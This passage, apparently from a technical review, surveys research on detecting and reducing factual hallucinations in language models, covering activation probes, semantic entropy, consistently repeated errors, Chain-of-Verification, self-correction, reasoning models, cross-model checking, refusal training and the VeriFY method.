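Two findings are relevant to chatbots that should sometimes abstain. The models became less accurate and less well calibrated when the researchers replaced one option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above". Models trained with reinforcement learning looked badly calibrated at first, but a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. At least on those tests, post-training had distorted the models' confidence without erasing the information behind it.

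P(True) needs a proposed answer, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly. They call this P(IK), for "I know". The training target for each question was the fraction of the model's own sampled answers that were correct. After training on trivia questions alone, a model could partly separate the mathematics, programming and story-completion tasks it would get right from those it would get wrong, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document with relevant information, though the training had used questions without such documents.

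A high P(IK) could mean that the model knows the fact, or only that the question looks easy. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Some of the signal therefore depends on what a particular model has learned, but because the difference was small, much of it may reflect how hard the questions are in general.

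### Reading the activations

A model represents each token as a vector of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer of the network to the next. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these activations, such as whether an answer is false. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It takes almost no computing, whereas repeated sampling multiplies the computing needed for an answer.

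A model's activations sometimes contain information that doesn't show in its answer. A 2023 study by Slobodkin and colleagues, summarized in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), found indications that models represent whether a question can be answered, even when they make up an answer to an unanswerable one.

Research on the internal workings of models offers similar evidence. According to Obeso and colleagues, studies by Ferrando and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues found "features" that correspond to whether a model knows an entity, such as a person or a place. A feature here is a direction in the space of a model's activations, which can lie more or less far along it. These features also affect whether the model attempts an answer or abstains.

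This is evidence for something like an internal switch between answering and declining, but recognizing a name is different from having a particular fact about it. A model's training data may include a lot about a town and nothing about its station. If the familiar town is enough to activate the feature, the model could invent the station's opening date. A detector based only on such features would miss these inventions, which is one reason to train probes on answers as well as on names.

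### Probes that predict disagreement

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations. For each training question, they recorded the activations during one answer, sampled ten more answers, calculated the semantic entropy of those ten and labelled it high or low. Once trained to predict this label, the probe needs only a single answer to each new question. Training requires no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own answers.

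The probe worked nearly as well on activations from just before the first word of the answer, so a program could abstain before the model had written anything. To check that the probe was picking up more than the style of a question, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted entropy also fell, although its training had included no passages.

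These probes did about as well on familiar kinds of question as probes trained directly on whether answers were right. They did better on a set of questions left out of training, by 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points out of 100, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on right and wrong answers picks up clues specific to its subject, such as a topic the model does well on, that don't help elsewhere. The new probes still did worse than sampling ten answers.

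But a probe trained to predict entropy can't be expected to detect errors that entropy misses. If the model gives the same false date ten times, the entropy is zero, so the model's activations on that question are labeled safe in the probe's training data.

### Probes that mark single words

Most chatbot answers run to several paragraphs, and one false date among thirty true details doesn't make the whole answer false. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained probes that score every token as the model writes it.

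The researchers needed text with a label for each name, date and citation, so they collected more than 20,000 prompts that call for detailed answers on subjects such as virology, famous people, scientific references and court cases. Several open models answered samples of these prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two labels counted as hallucinations. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the labels from activations near the model's final layer.

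Often only part of a phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last two digits. To allow for this, the probe's training target shifted gradually from scoring every token in the phrase to giving a high score to at least one token in a false phrase and to none in a true one.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long factual answers from the larger of the two Llama models, which has 70 billion weights, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A second version, which also trains small additions to the model's weights, reached 0.90. These additions can change what the model writes, though the researchers found a way to keep the changes very small.

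The probes also worked well on subjects outside their training data. The linear probe again scored 0.87 on medical answers, and it scored 0.86 on mathematics problems, which contain few names or dates to check. The length of the texts mattered more than their subject. On long texts, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long texts. On short answers, probes trained on long texts scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short answers. Much earlier detection work used short answers, so its scores probably overstate how well the same probes would do in ordinary chatbot use.

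These scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, which are imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probes also target false items more than false relationships, such as a sentence that credits a real scientist with somebody else's real discovery.

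*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same design but replaces the linear formula with a small neural network, arguing that linear probes capture only shallow patterns. It reports better detection and shorter training.

### Whose knowledge does a probe read?

A probe can flag invented details without detecting the act of inventing them. Obeso and colleagues had one model read text that another had written, and applied the reader's probe. Across five models, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe judged its own model's text. The reader took no part in the writing, so it can't contain any trace of how the other model came up with a date. Its probe must be using something that arises from reading the text alone, such as a mismatch between the date and what the reader has learned, or a kind of detail that is often invented.

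Probes on larger models did better on text from every source, and all probes did worse on text by larger models. This is what one would expect if a small model lacks the facts needed to check text from a model that has stored more. The larger models' probes also had more adjustable weights, which may explain part of their advantage. The signal therefore looks more like a quick check of a claim against a model's stored knowledge than like awareness of having guessed. Such a check can fail when the stored knowledge is wrong or missing.

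### Errors that never vary

Consistency checks can't catch stable errors, the false answers that a model gives every time, so the checks' value depends on how common these errors are. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted them in nine models from the Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family, with between 1 and 72 billion weights, using trivia and school science questions. For every wrong answer given at temperature 0, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning.

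Larger models made far fewer errors in which the answers varied. The number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The definition of a stable error is strict in that a single different answer among 15 reclassifies it, but some of these errors might have varied at the higher temperature that Farquhar and colleagues used. The models also date from 2024. If the trend holds for larger models, checking whether answers agree will become a less useful way to detect errors as chatbots improve.

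The same researchers then tested how well different detectors separate each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges below cover four models and both sets of questions.

| AUROC of detector | Errors that vary | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's verdict on its answer, P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
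| Probe, trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails on stable errors partly by definition, since these are the errors on which the answers agree. A score below 0.5 means that stable errors looked safer than right answers, some of which do vary. The other detectors' results are more informative, because an answer the model always gives can still have a low token probability or be judged "false". All of these detectors also did worse on stable errors. The probes remained partly useful, but lost more of their ability when the test questions came from the other set.

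Pesaranghader and Li propose measuring calibration to deal with confident errors. This can reveal that a model is overconfident, which is worth knowing before a company relies on it. But calibration is an average, so it can't identify which confident answers are wrong.

Checking answers with a second model is more promising. The 70-billion-weight Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which the 14-billion-weight Qwen model made stable errors. This low overlap suggests that most stable errors don't come from mistakes copied across the web, like the one in the misprinted guidebook described earlier, because two models trained on much of the same web should share more of those. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open and mention both common misconceptions in the training text and biases from later training. The Llama model was also five times larger, so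 it may have learned some of the facts that the Qwen model lacked.

They used this lack of overlap to build a better detector. A second model reads the question and answer, and the detector combines a score from a probe on its activations with the score from the first model's probe. With a probe trained on the other set of questions, the AUROC for stable errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little. When the second model was a much larger one of the same family, the best combination gave no weight to the first model's activations.

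### What a detector does in use

It is hard to tell from an AUROC what a user would notice. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a detector flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. If the chatbot withholds every flagged answer, it delivers 830 answers, 20 of them wrong. The error rate among delivered answers falls from 10% to about 2.4%, but 90 of the 170 withheld answers are right.

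For an initial error rate e, a detector that flags a share r of wrong answers and a share f of right ones leaves a delivered error rate of

e(1 − r) ÷ [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The same detector has very different effects depending on how often the chatbot is wrong to begin with:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Share of flags that are justified | Error rate after withholding |
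|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 750 | 600 | 25 | 96% | 40% |

Most warnings are false alarms when errors are rare, and users may learn to ignore them. If most answers are wrong, as o4-mini's were on SimpleQA, nearly all the warnings are justified, but the answers without a warning are still unreliable.

Whether withholding answers is worthwhile depends on how bad a false answer is. In the middle case, the program gives up 90 right answers to avoid 80 wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, the detector lowers the total slightly, from 900 − 100 = 800 to 810 − 20 = 790. With a penalty of 3 points, it raises the total from 900 − 300 = 600 to 810 − 60 = 750. The detector breaks even at a penalty of about 1.1 points.

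Stable errors limit how many wrong answers a sampling method can find. If 40 of the 100 errors are stable and the detector flags these no more often than right answers, it catches about 4 of them. Even if it catches all the other 60, it flags only about 64 of the 100 errors, and 4.3% of the delivered answers are still false.

The detector in this example catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of right answers. At the same false alarm rate, Obeso and colleagues' better probe caught 95% of the larger Llama model's wrong trivia answers, but only 72% of the false names and dates in its long factual answers.

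Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to interrupt answers. While the Llama model answered SimpleQA questions, a program checked every token's score and, if any score passed a threshold, stopped the answer and returned "I don't know" instead. Without this check, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but a threshold low enough to meaningfully reduce false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider this loss too large for real use.

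Long answers give a detector more chances to be wrong. If an answer contains 20 correct names and dates, and each has an independent 10% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A program that withheld every flagged answer would therefore withhold most long answers, including flawless ones. Showing the answer with the doubtful words marked avoids this, and lets the user or a search program see which details to look up.

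## Does questioning its own answer make a model more accurate?

A detector can show that an answer is doubtful, but it doesn't supply a better one. The simplest way to look for a better answer is to ask the model to check the one it gave. This method uses no new training or outside sources, so any improvement has to come from what the model has already learned.

### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known procedure of this kind comes from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a user asks which stations on a branch line opened before 1880. The procedure has four steps:

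1. The model writes a draft as usual: "Aldwick, Thornby and Linfold."
2. The program shows the model the request and the draft, and asks for questions that would test the draft. The model writes "When did Aldwick station open?" and the same question for Thornby and Linfold.
3. The program puts each question to the model separately, without the draft. The model answers 1868, 1884 and 1876.
4. The program shows the model the draft together with the questions and answers. The model drops Thornby and replies "Aldwick and Linfold."

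A model can list Thornby among the stations open by 1880 because, in the draft, it only has to continue a list of stations on that line, and Thornby is a likely next name. A direct question makes it predict the opening date, so it can then answer 1884. Dhuliawala and his co-authors measured this difference with Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about single names correctly.

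The model has to answer the questions without seeing the draft. If it can see a draft that lists Thornby among the stations open before 1880, it is more likely to answer with a date such as 1874, and may confirm its own mistake. Asking "When did Thornby open?" also works better than asking "Did Thornby open before 1880?", because models tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggests.

The researchers tested the procedure on 56 requests for lists, such as politicians born in Boston. The share of names that were correct rose from 17% to 29% when the model could see its draft while answering the questions, and to 36% when it couldn't. With the draft hidden, the average number of false names per list fell by about three-quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

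Checking removed fewer supported facts from biographies. The share of facts that an automatic fact-checker could support rose from 56% to 64% with the draft hidden, and to 71% when the model also compared each new answer with the draft in a separate step. The average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 9.3 supported facts before the check and 8.8 after it, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

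Llama 65B made far more mistakes than current chatbots, so these gains are historical. But the procedure's main limit still applies. It removes only errors that the model avoids when asked directly. If the model wrongly dates Thornby to 1874 every time, the third step confirms the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for specialized fields such as engineering, where details change often.

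### When reconsidering makes answers worse

A month after Chain-of-Verification appeared, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that self-correction could make models less accurate. They had each model answer a question, then review its answer for problems and answer again, up to two times. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

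| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, questions combining several facts | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

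The test in the last row is the closest to factual recall, but it covers only 100 questions. Rewording the request for a review didn't reverse the result on the mathematics and common-sense tests.

Reviewing an answer can turn a right answer into a wrong one as well as the reverse. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of right answers that the review spoils, and w the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The accuracy after the review is

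a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

so the review helps only if (1 − a)w is greater than ac. At 95% accuracy, a model that repairs half of its wrong answers gains 2.5 points, but it loses all of this if it also spoils about 2.6% of its right answers. The more accurate a model already is, the more reliable its reviews have to be.

Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to programs that used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so replacing wrong answers with random untried options, and stopping at the right one, would raise the score to 87.9% in two rounds without any review.

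Other gains came from poor first instructions. In one task the model had to write a text containing all the words on a list, but only the request for a review made this requirement clear. In the published results, self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first request, the model scored 81.8 before any self-correction, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

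### When is checking easier than answering?

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed this research and set conditions for a fair test. The model should get the best available instructions for its first answer, and the system must not use the correct answer. Under these conditions, they found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on ordinary tasks through prompting alone. Models could usually revise an answer well when they received reliable feedback, but they had difficulty producing that feedback themselves.

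Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks in which checking is clearly easier than answering, and give Chain-of-Verification as their example. A model can check a list of stations by asking a separate question about each one, which is simpler than the original request. But a single date can't be split up, so to check whether Thornby opened in 1884, a model without sources has to recall the date again, which was its original task.

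The two experiments also differed in what the model was shown. Huang and colleagues' models were given their earlier answer to review, often with an instruction to report any serious problems. Such an instruction can push a model to change a right answer. Seeing the draft can also lead a model to repeat its mistakes, as it tended to do in the weaker version of Chain-of-Verification. Answering fresh questions without the draft avoids both problems, although it can't add missing knowledge.

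Neither result shows whether self-correction is the best use of the extra computation. Dhuliawala and colleagues mostly compared their method with answers written in one go, and Kamoi and colleagues criticize many studies for not comparing self-correction with stronger alternatives, such as a majority vote among several answers.

Later work on mathematics is more favourable. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' written solutions and found that a range of open models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, corrected them as they continued. But a model can redo a faulty mathematical step using the information in the problem, while it can't work out an opening date from the question alone.

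### Reasoning models and recall

Many current chatbots use reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long line of thought before the final answer. While doing this, the model may suggest an answer, look for problems and try another, so some self-checking happens before the user sees anything. Several models let users switch this thinking off, so researchers can measure its effect without comparing models that have learned different facts.

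*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) made this comparison on 800 SimpleQA questions, without search. The table gives percentages of all questions. The net score is correct answers minus wrong ones.

| Model | Correct, without → with thinking | Wrong, without → with thinking | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | −4.4 → 26.5 |
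| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | −67.4 → −18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | −16.5 → −25.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | −14.5 → −20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | −73.3 → −26.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | −44.6 → −29.7 |

With thinking, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer false ones. The small Qwen models gave no more right answers but declined to answer far more often. Gemini and Claude gave more right answers, but their false answers increased by more. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

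In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps a model answer questions that need no calculation. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a corrected set of SimpleQA questions. The model got 20.6% right without thinking and about 28% right with it. When the researchers replaced its thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it got 26.2% right. Much of the gain in single answers therefore came without meaningful reasoning, let alone checking. Part of it came from the extra computation a model performs as it processes more tokens.

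The content of the thinking also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with thinking switched off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. It also answered correctly without thinking when the researchers gave it facts from that list with the answer removed. They attributed most of the gain from thinking to related facts like these, measuring the gain by whether any of up to 100 attempts was right.

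The model can invent those facts too. Gekhman and his colleagues had another program check them by web search. When all the facts in the reasoning were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

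Thinking may also make models better at checking. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qwen3 models were better at finding and correcting false passages in a text when thinking was switched on. On a second test set, they caught more hallucinations and gave fewer "uncertain" verdicts.

### Does longer thinking help?

Zhao and his co-authors tested 14 reasoning models at several lengths of thinking. They found little sign that more thinking improves recall further, even if some thinking helps. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 mini's share of false answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

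Most of the change came from how often the models answered instead of declining. When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, thought for longer, 95% of its new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined after shorter thinking. The few models that gave fewer false answers after longer thinking usually did so because they declined more often.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a pattern like confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In one case, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the wrong year. They also note that wrong answers first appear 46% of the way through short lines of thought but 17% of the way through long ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the long ones have over eight times as many tokens, so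 the wrong answer may come after more tokens in them than in the short ones.

Part of the limit is mathematical. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and let I be the information that a trained model contains about the right one. Whatever procedure a program runs on the model, its output can't contain more than I, because everything the program sees comes from the model. A standard result, Fano's inequality, then gives

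chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2)/ln m

For a birthday the model has never seen, I = 0 and m = 365, so the lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.69/5.90, or about 88%. Blind guessing is wrong 99.7% of the time. The bound applies to long thinking, repeated sampling and self-verification. It still allows these methods to improve accuracy when a model has stored a fact but fails to produce it.

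*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that thinking helps leading models recall many facts they would otherwise miss. The models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts tested when answering directly, but only 11–12% with thinking. Most of the remaining errors were on facts the models had stored. Thinking is therefore more useful than the birthday example implies, at least for facts like those tested.

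Other results vary with the question and the comparison:

- *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) uses the name "thinking-induced hallucination" for cases in which a Qwen3 model answers a trivia question correctly without thinking and wrongly with it.
- On long factual answers, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B less precise than their non-reasoning counterparts. QwQ's precision was 38%, compared with 51%, although it gave more detail.
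- *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about things that don't exist. Reasoning models invented more about them than other models did, but a larger allowance for thinking didn't make this worse. With gpt-oss-20b, medium effort produced fewer hallucinations than low effort.

Training is one likely cause of the extra false answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even when a question had no answer. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) also concludes that the effect depends on how developers carry out post-training. But comparisons between separate models can't isolate the cause. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 sources and found no matched comparison showing that a particular change improved reasoning while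 making a model less reliable on facts.

### Asking other models

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, a second opinion might catch them. In multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and may revise its own, sometimes over several rounds. In cross-examination, a second model asks the first follow-up questions about a claim and looks for contradictions. If a chatbot says that Thornby opened in 1874, the second model might ask which stations were open in 1880.

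Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0% after two rounds of debate, which required nine responses. A majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. The researchers concluded that debate worked mainly as another way to find the answer most attempts agreed on, and that criticism added little.

Voting is less useful for recalling facts. Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote among up to 15 answers from the same model. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on SimpleQA rose by only about one point, but its false answers fell by eight points. Nearly three-quarters of the false answers that the vote removed became abstentions rather than correct answers, so the vote acted mostly as a consistency check.

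### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Copies of one model share all its stable errors. Models from different companies might not, but they have learned from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

Across 71 models on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a second set with more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing a weak checker with a strong one therefore adds knowledge, but the strong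 checker's errors are also more like those of other strong models.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers, and a second model checks them against its own answers, 60 of which are also wrong. If the second model makes the same mistake as the chatbot on 60% of those 60 questions, it will approve 36 of the 100 errors. If it chose at random among three wrong options, it would approve only 20. It will also reject right answers to questions that it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found both effects when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

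Models' errors can overlap more in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models would share errors in ordinary chatbot use, because they offer only a few wrong answers and one is often designed to look attractive. When Tan and colleagues used questions without options, a second model consistently repeated only about a tenth of the first model's stable errors. Mistakes in the tests also inflate the overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models had apparently answered wrongly. On one question, all 37 had chosen the same option, but some of the agreement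 came from flaws in the test.

Disagreement between different models is therefore a useful warning, even where a vote doesn't improve accuracy, but it doesn't show which answer to keep. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but identifying the right answer would have required evidence about the law.

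## Can the habit of checking be trained into the model?

The checks described so far mostly don't change the model's weights. Developers can also use post-training to teach the model to check its own answers, or at least to decline when it is likely to be wrong. This training requires a signal that distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and researchers have tried signals ranging from an answer key to the consistency of the model's own answers.

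### Teaching a model to refuse

The simplest method is refusal training. The developer asks the model questions with known answers and replaces each wrong answer with "I don't know". Fine-tuning on the result should teach the model to keep giving its right answers and to decline questions it would get wrong. Meta used a version called knowledge probing on its Llama 3 models.

Training the model on the right answers instead can make it give more wrong ones. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on reference answers and tested it without search on four sets of factual questions. Its right answers fell from 32% to 25%, and its wrong answers rose from 53% to 75%. They suggest this is probably because training on facts a model never learned encourages it to answer beyond its knowledge.

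Refusal training reduces false answers, but a model can learn to refuse too much. In a version called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and substituted "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong. Even so, a model trained this way on factual questions declined 91% of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Those problems contain all the information needed to solve them, so missing facts can't explain the refusals.

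### Practising on written-out checks

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train a model to go through a check before it decides whether to answer. Their method, VeriFY, uses "verification traces", texts that each record one complete check. A trace has five stages, and one of the published examples runs as follows:

1. The model answers a question as it normally would. Asked who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared, it names Dwight Eisenhower.
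2. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a verification question. Here it asks which US leader was in office in the year the strip began.
3. The model answers the verification question without seeing its first answer. It names Harry Truman.
4. The model answers the original question again, now with the verification question and its answer in view. It names Truman.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. They don't, so the trace ends with a statement that the model doesn't know enough to answer.

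Truman was the right answer, but the trace still ends in a refusal because the judgment depends only on whether the answers agree. Chain-of-Verification uses the new answers to revise the draft, while VeriFY uses them only to decide whether to keep the draft or refuse to answer.

The larger model has nine ways of writing the verification question. If the model has called Toronto the capital of Canada, the larger model can reword the original question, reverse it ("Toronto is the capital of which country?") or ask about a consequence, such as where Parliament would sit. Of the single methods, rewording worked best by a small margin. Results improved as methods were combined, up to about four, and got slightly worse with more.

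After training, the model writes all the stages itself, and the user sees only the final answer or refusal. The model therefore has its first answer in its context when it answers the verification question. The same was true in the weaker version of Chain-of-Verification, where models tended to confirm their own drafts. The training has to overcome that tendency by having the model imitate answers it wrote without the draft in its context.

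### Keeping false answers out of the lesson

Fine-tuning on a text makes every token in it more probable. The *Peanuts* trace contains the statement that Eisenhower was president in 1950, so a model trained on the whole trace becomes slightly more likely to make that claim, even though it is rejected later in the trace.

Altinisik and colleagues deal with this by masking, which means leaving certain stages out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. They first label each answer as true or false. For the two answers to the original question they use an answer key, and for the answer to the verification question they rely on two other models agreeing. In the version they call minimal masking, the loss for one trace is

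L = −Σⱼ (1 − Hⱼ) Σₜ log pθ(t | x, s<ⱼ, t<)

Here x is the question and sⱼ is stage j of the trace. Hⱼ is 1 if that stage contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. The second sum runs over the tokens t in the stage. The last factor, pθ, is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to token t given the question, all earlier stages (s<ⱼ) and the earlier tokens of the same stage (t<).

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5, that token adds −ln 0.5, or 0.69, to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces this to 0.11, so training pushes the probability up. For the stage that names Eisenhower, 1 − Hⱼ is 0, so its tokens add nothing to the loss, whatever their probability. But the stage is still part of s<ⱼ when the model trains on later stages. Training therefore teaches the model what to do after a false first answer without teaching it to give one.

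A stricter version, span masking, leaves out everything up to and including the last false stage. In the *Peanuts* trace, only the first stage is false, so the two versions have the same effect. If the revised answer had also been false, span masking would have kept only the judgment and the refusal.

Masking alone would not be enough. If the model had named Eisenhower both times, the trace would have ended with the verdict that the answers agree and the model should give its false answer. To avoid teaching this, Altinisik and colleagues keep a trace only if the first answer was right and the judge found agreement, or the first answer was wrong and the judge found disagreement. This filter requires the answer key, so the model doesn't learn from consistency alone under VeriFY. The filter also removes stable errors, the false answers that the model repeats, so the model gets no practice at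 declining to give them.

### What VeriFY gains and loses

Altinisik and colleagues trained eight models, with 2 to 12 billion weights, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They compared the results with those from refusal training and from a consistency check they call self-consistency. In this check, the model answers once at temperature 0 and several more times at temperature 1, and declines unless at least half of the later answers support the first. The table shows two of the models.

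| Per 100 TriviaQA questions | Gemma-2-9B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen2.5-3B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 4.0 |
| Refusal training | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 | 33.5 | 5.7 | 60.8 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 1.7 | 83.4 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 22.9 | 46.6 | 11.0 | 42.4 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 50.0 | 13.7 | 36.3 |
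| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 52.2 | 19.1 | 28.7 |

VeriFY with minimal masking more than halved Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers, with a net loss of only 2.7 right answers per 100 questions. The model declined 4.8 questions per 100 that it had previously got right, so it must have gained at least 2.1 right answers on other questions. Refusal training cut wrong answers further but reduced right answers by 12.7 per 100. At a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, VeriFY with minimal masking scores 64.6 and refusal training 57.4. Refusal training scores higher only when the penalty exceeds about 3.6 points.

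Self-consistency did nearly as well as VeriFY on Gemma-2-9B but failed on Qwen2.5-3B, where right answers fell from 55.5 to 14.8 per 100 and the model declined more than four-fifths of the questions. It seems to have failed at comparing answers. Altinisik and colleagues observed that the small Qwen and Llama models often couldn't judge reliably whether two answers agreed, and suggested that the check may need a more capable model as judge. VeriFY had such a judge, because the 27-billion-weight model made the comparisons in its training data. The Qwen result is therefore weak evidence against repeated sampling itself. For a model that can compare its own answers, the main advantage of VeriFY is that it avoids repeated sampling.

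The figures for masking also don't fully fit the argument that unmasked traces teach a model to give false answers. Five of the eight models gave fewer wrong answers without masking than with minimal masking, and Gemma-2-9B gave only 6.6 per 100 without masking. But all eight models kept more of their right answers with minimal masking. A model trained on unmasked traces may learn to start with a false answer even to some questions it could have got right, and then decline to answer after the check. For Gemma-2-9B, the unmasked version scores higher than minimal masking once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.2 points.

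### Unfamiliar questions and borrowed traces

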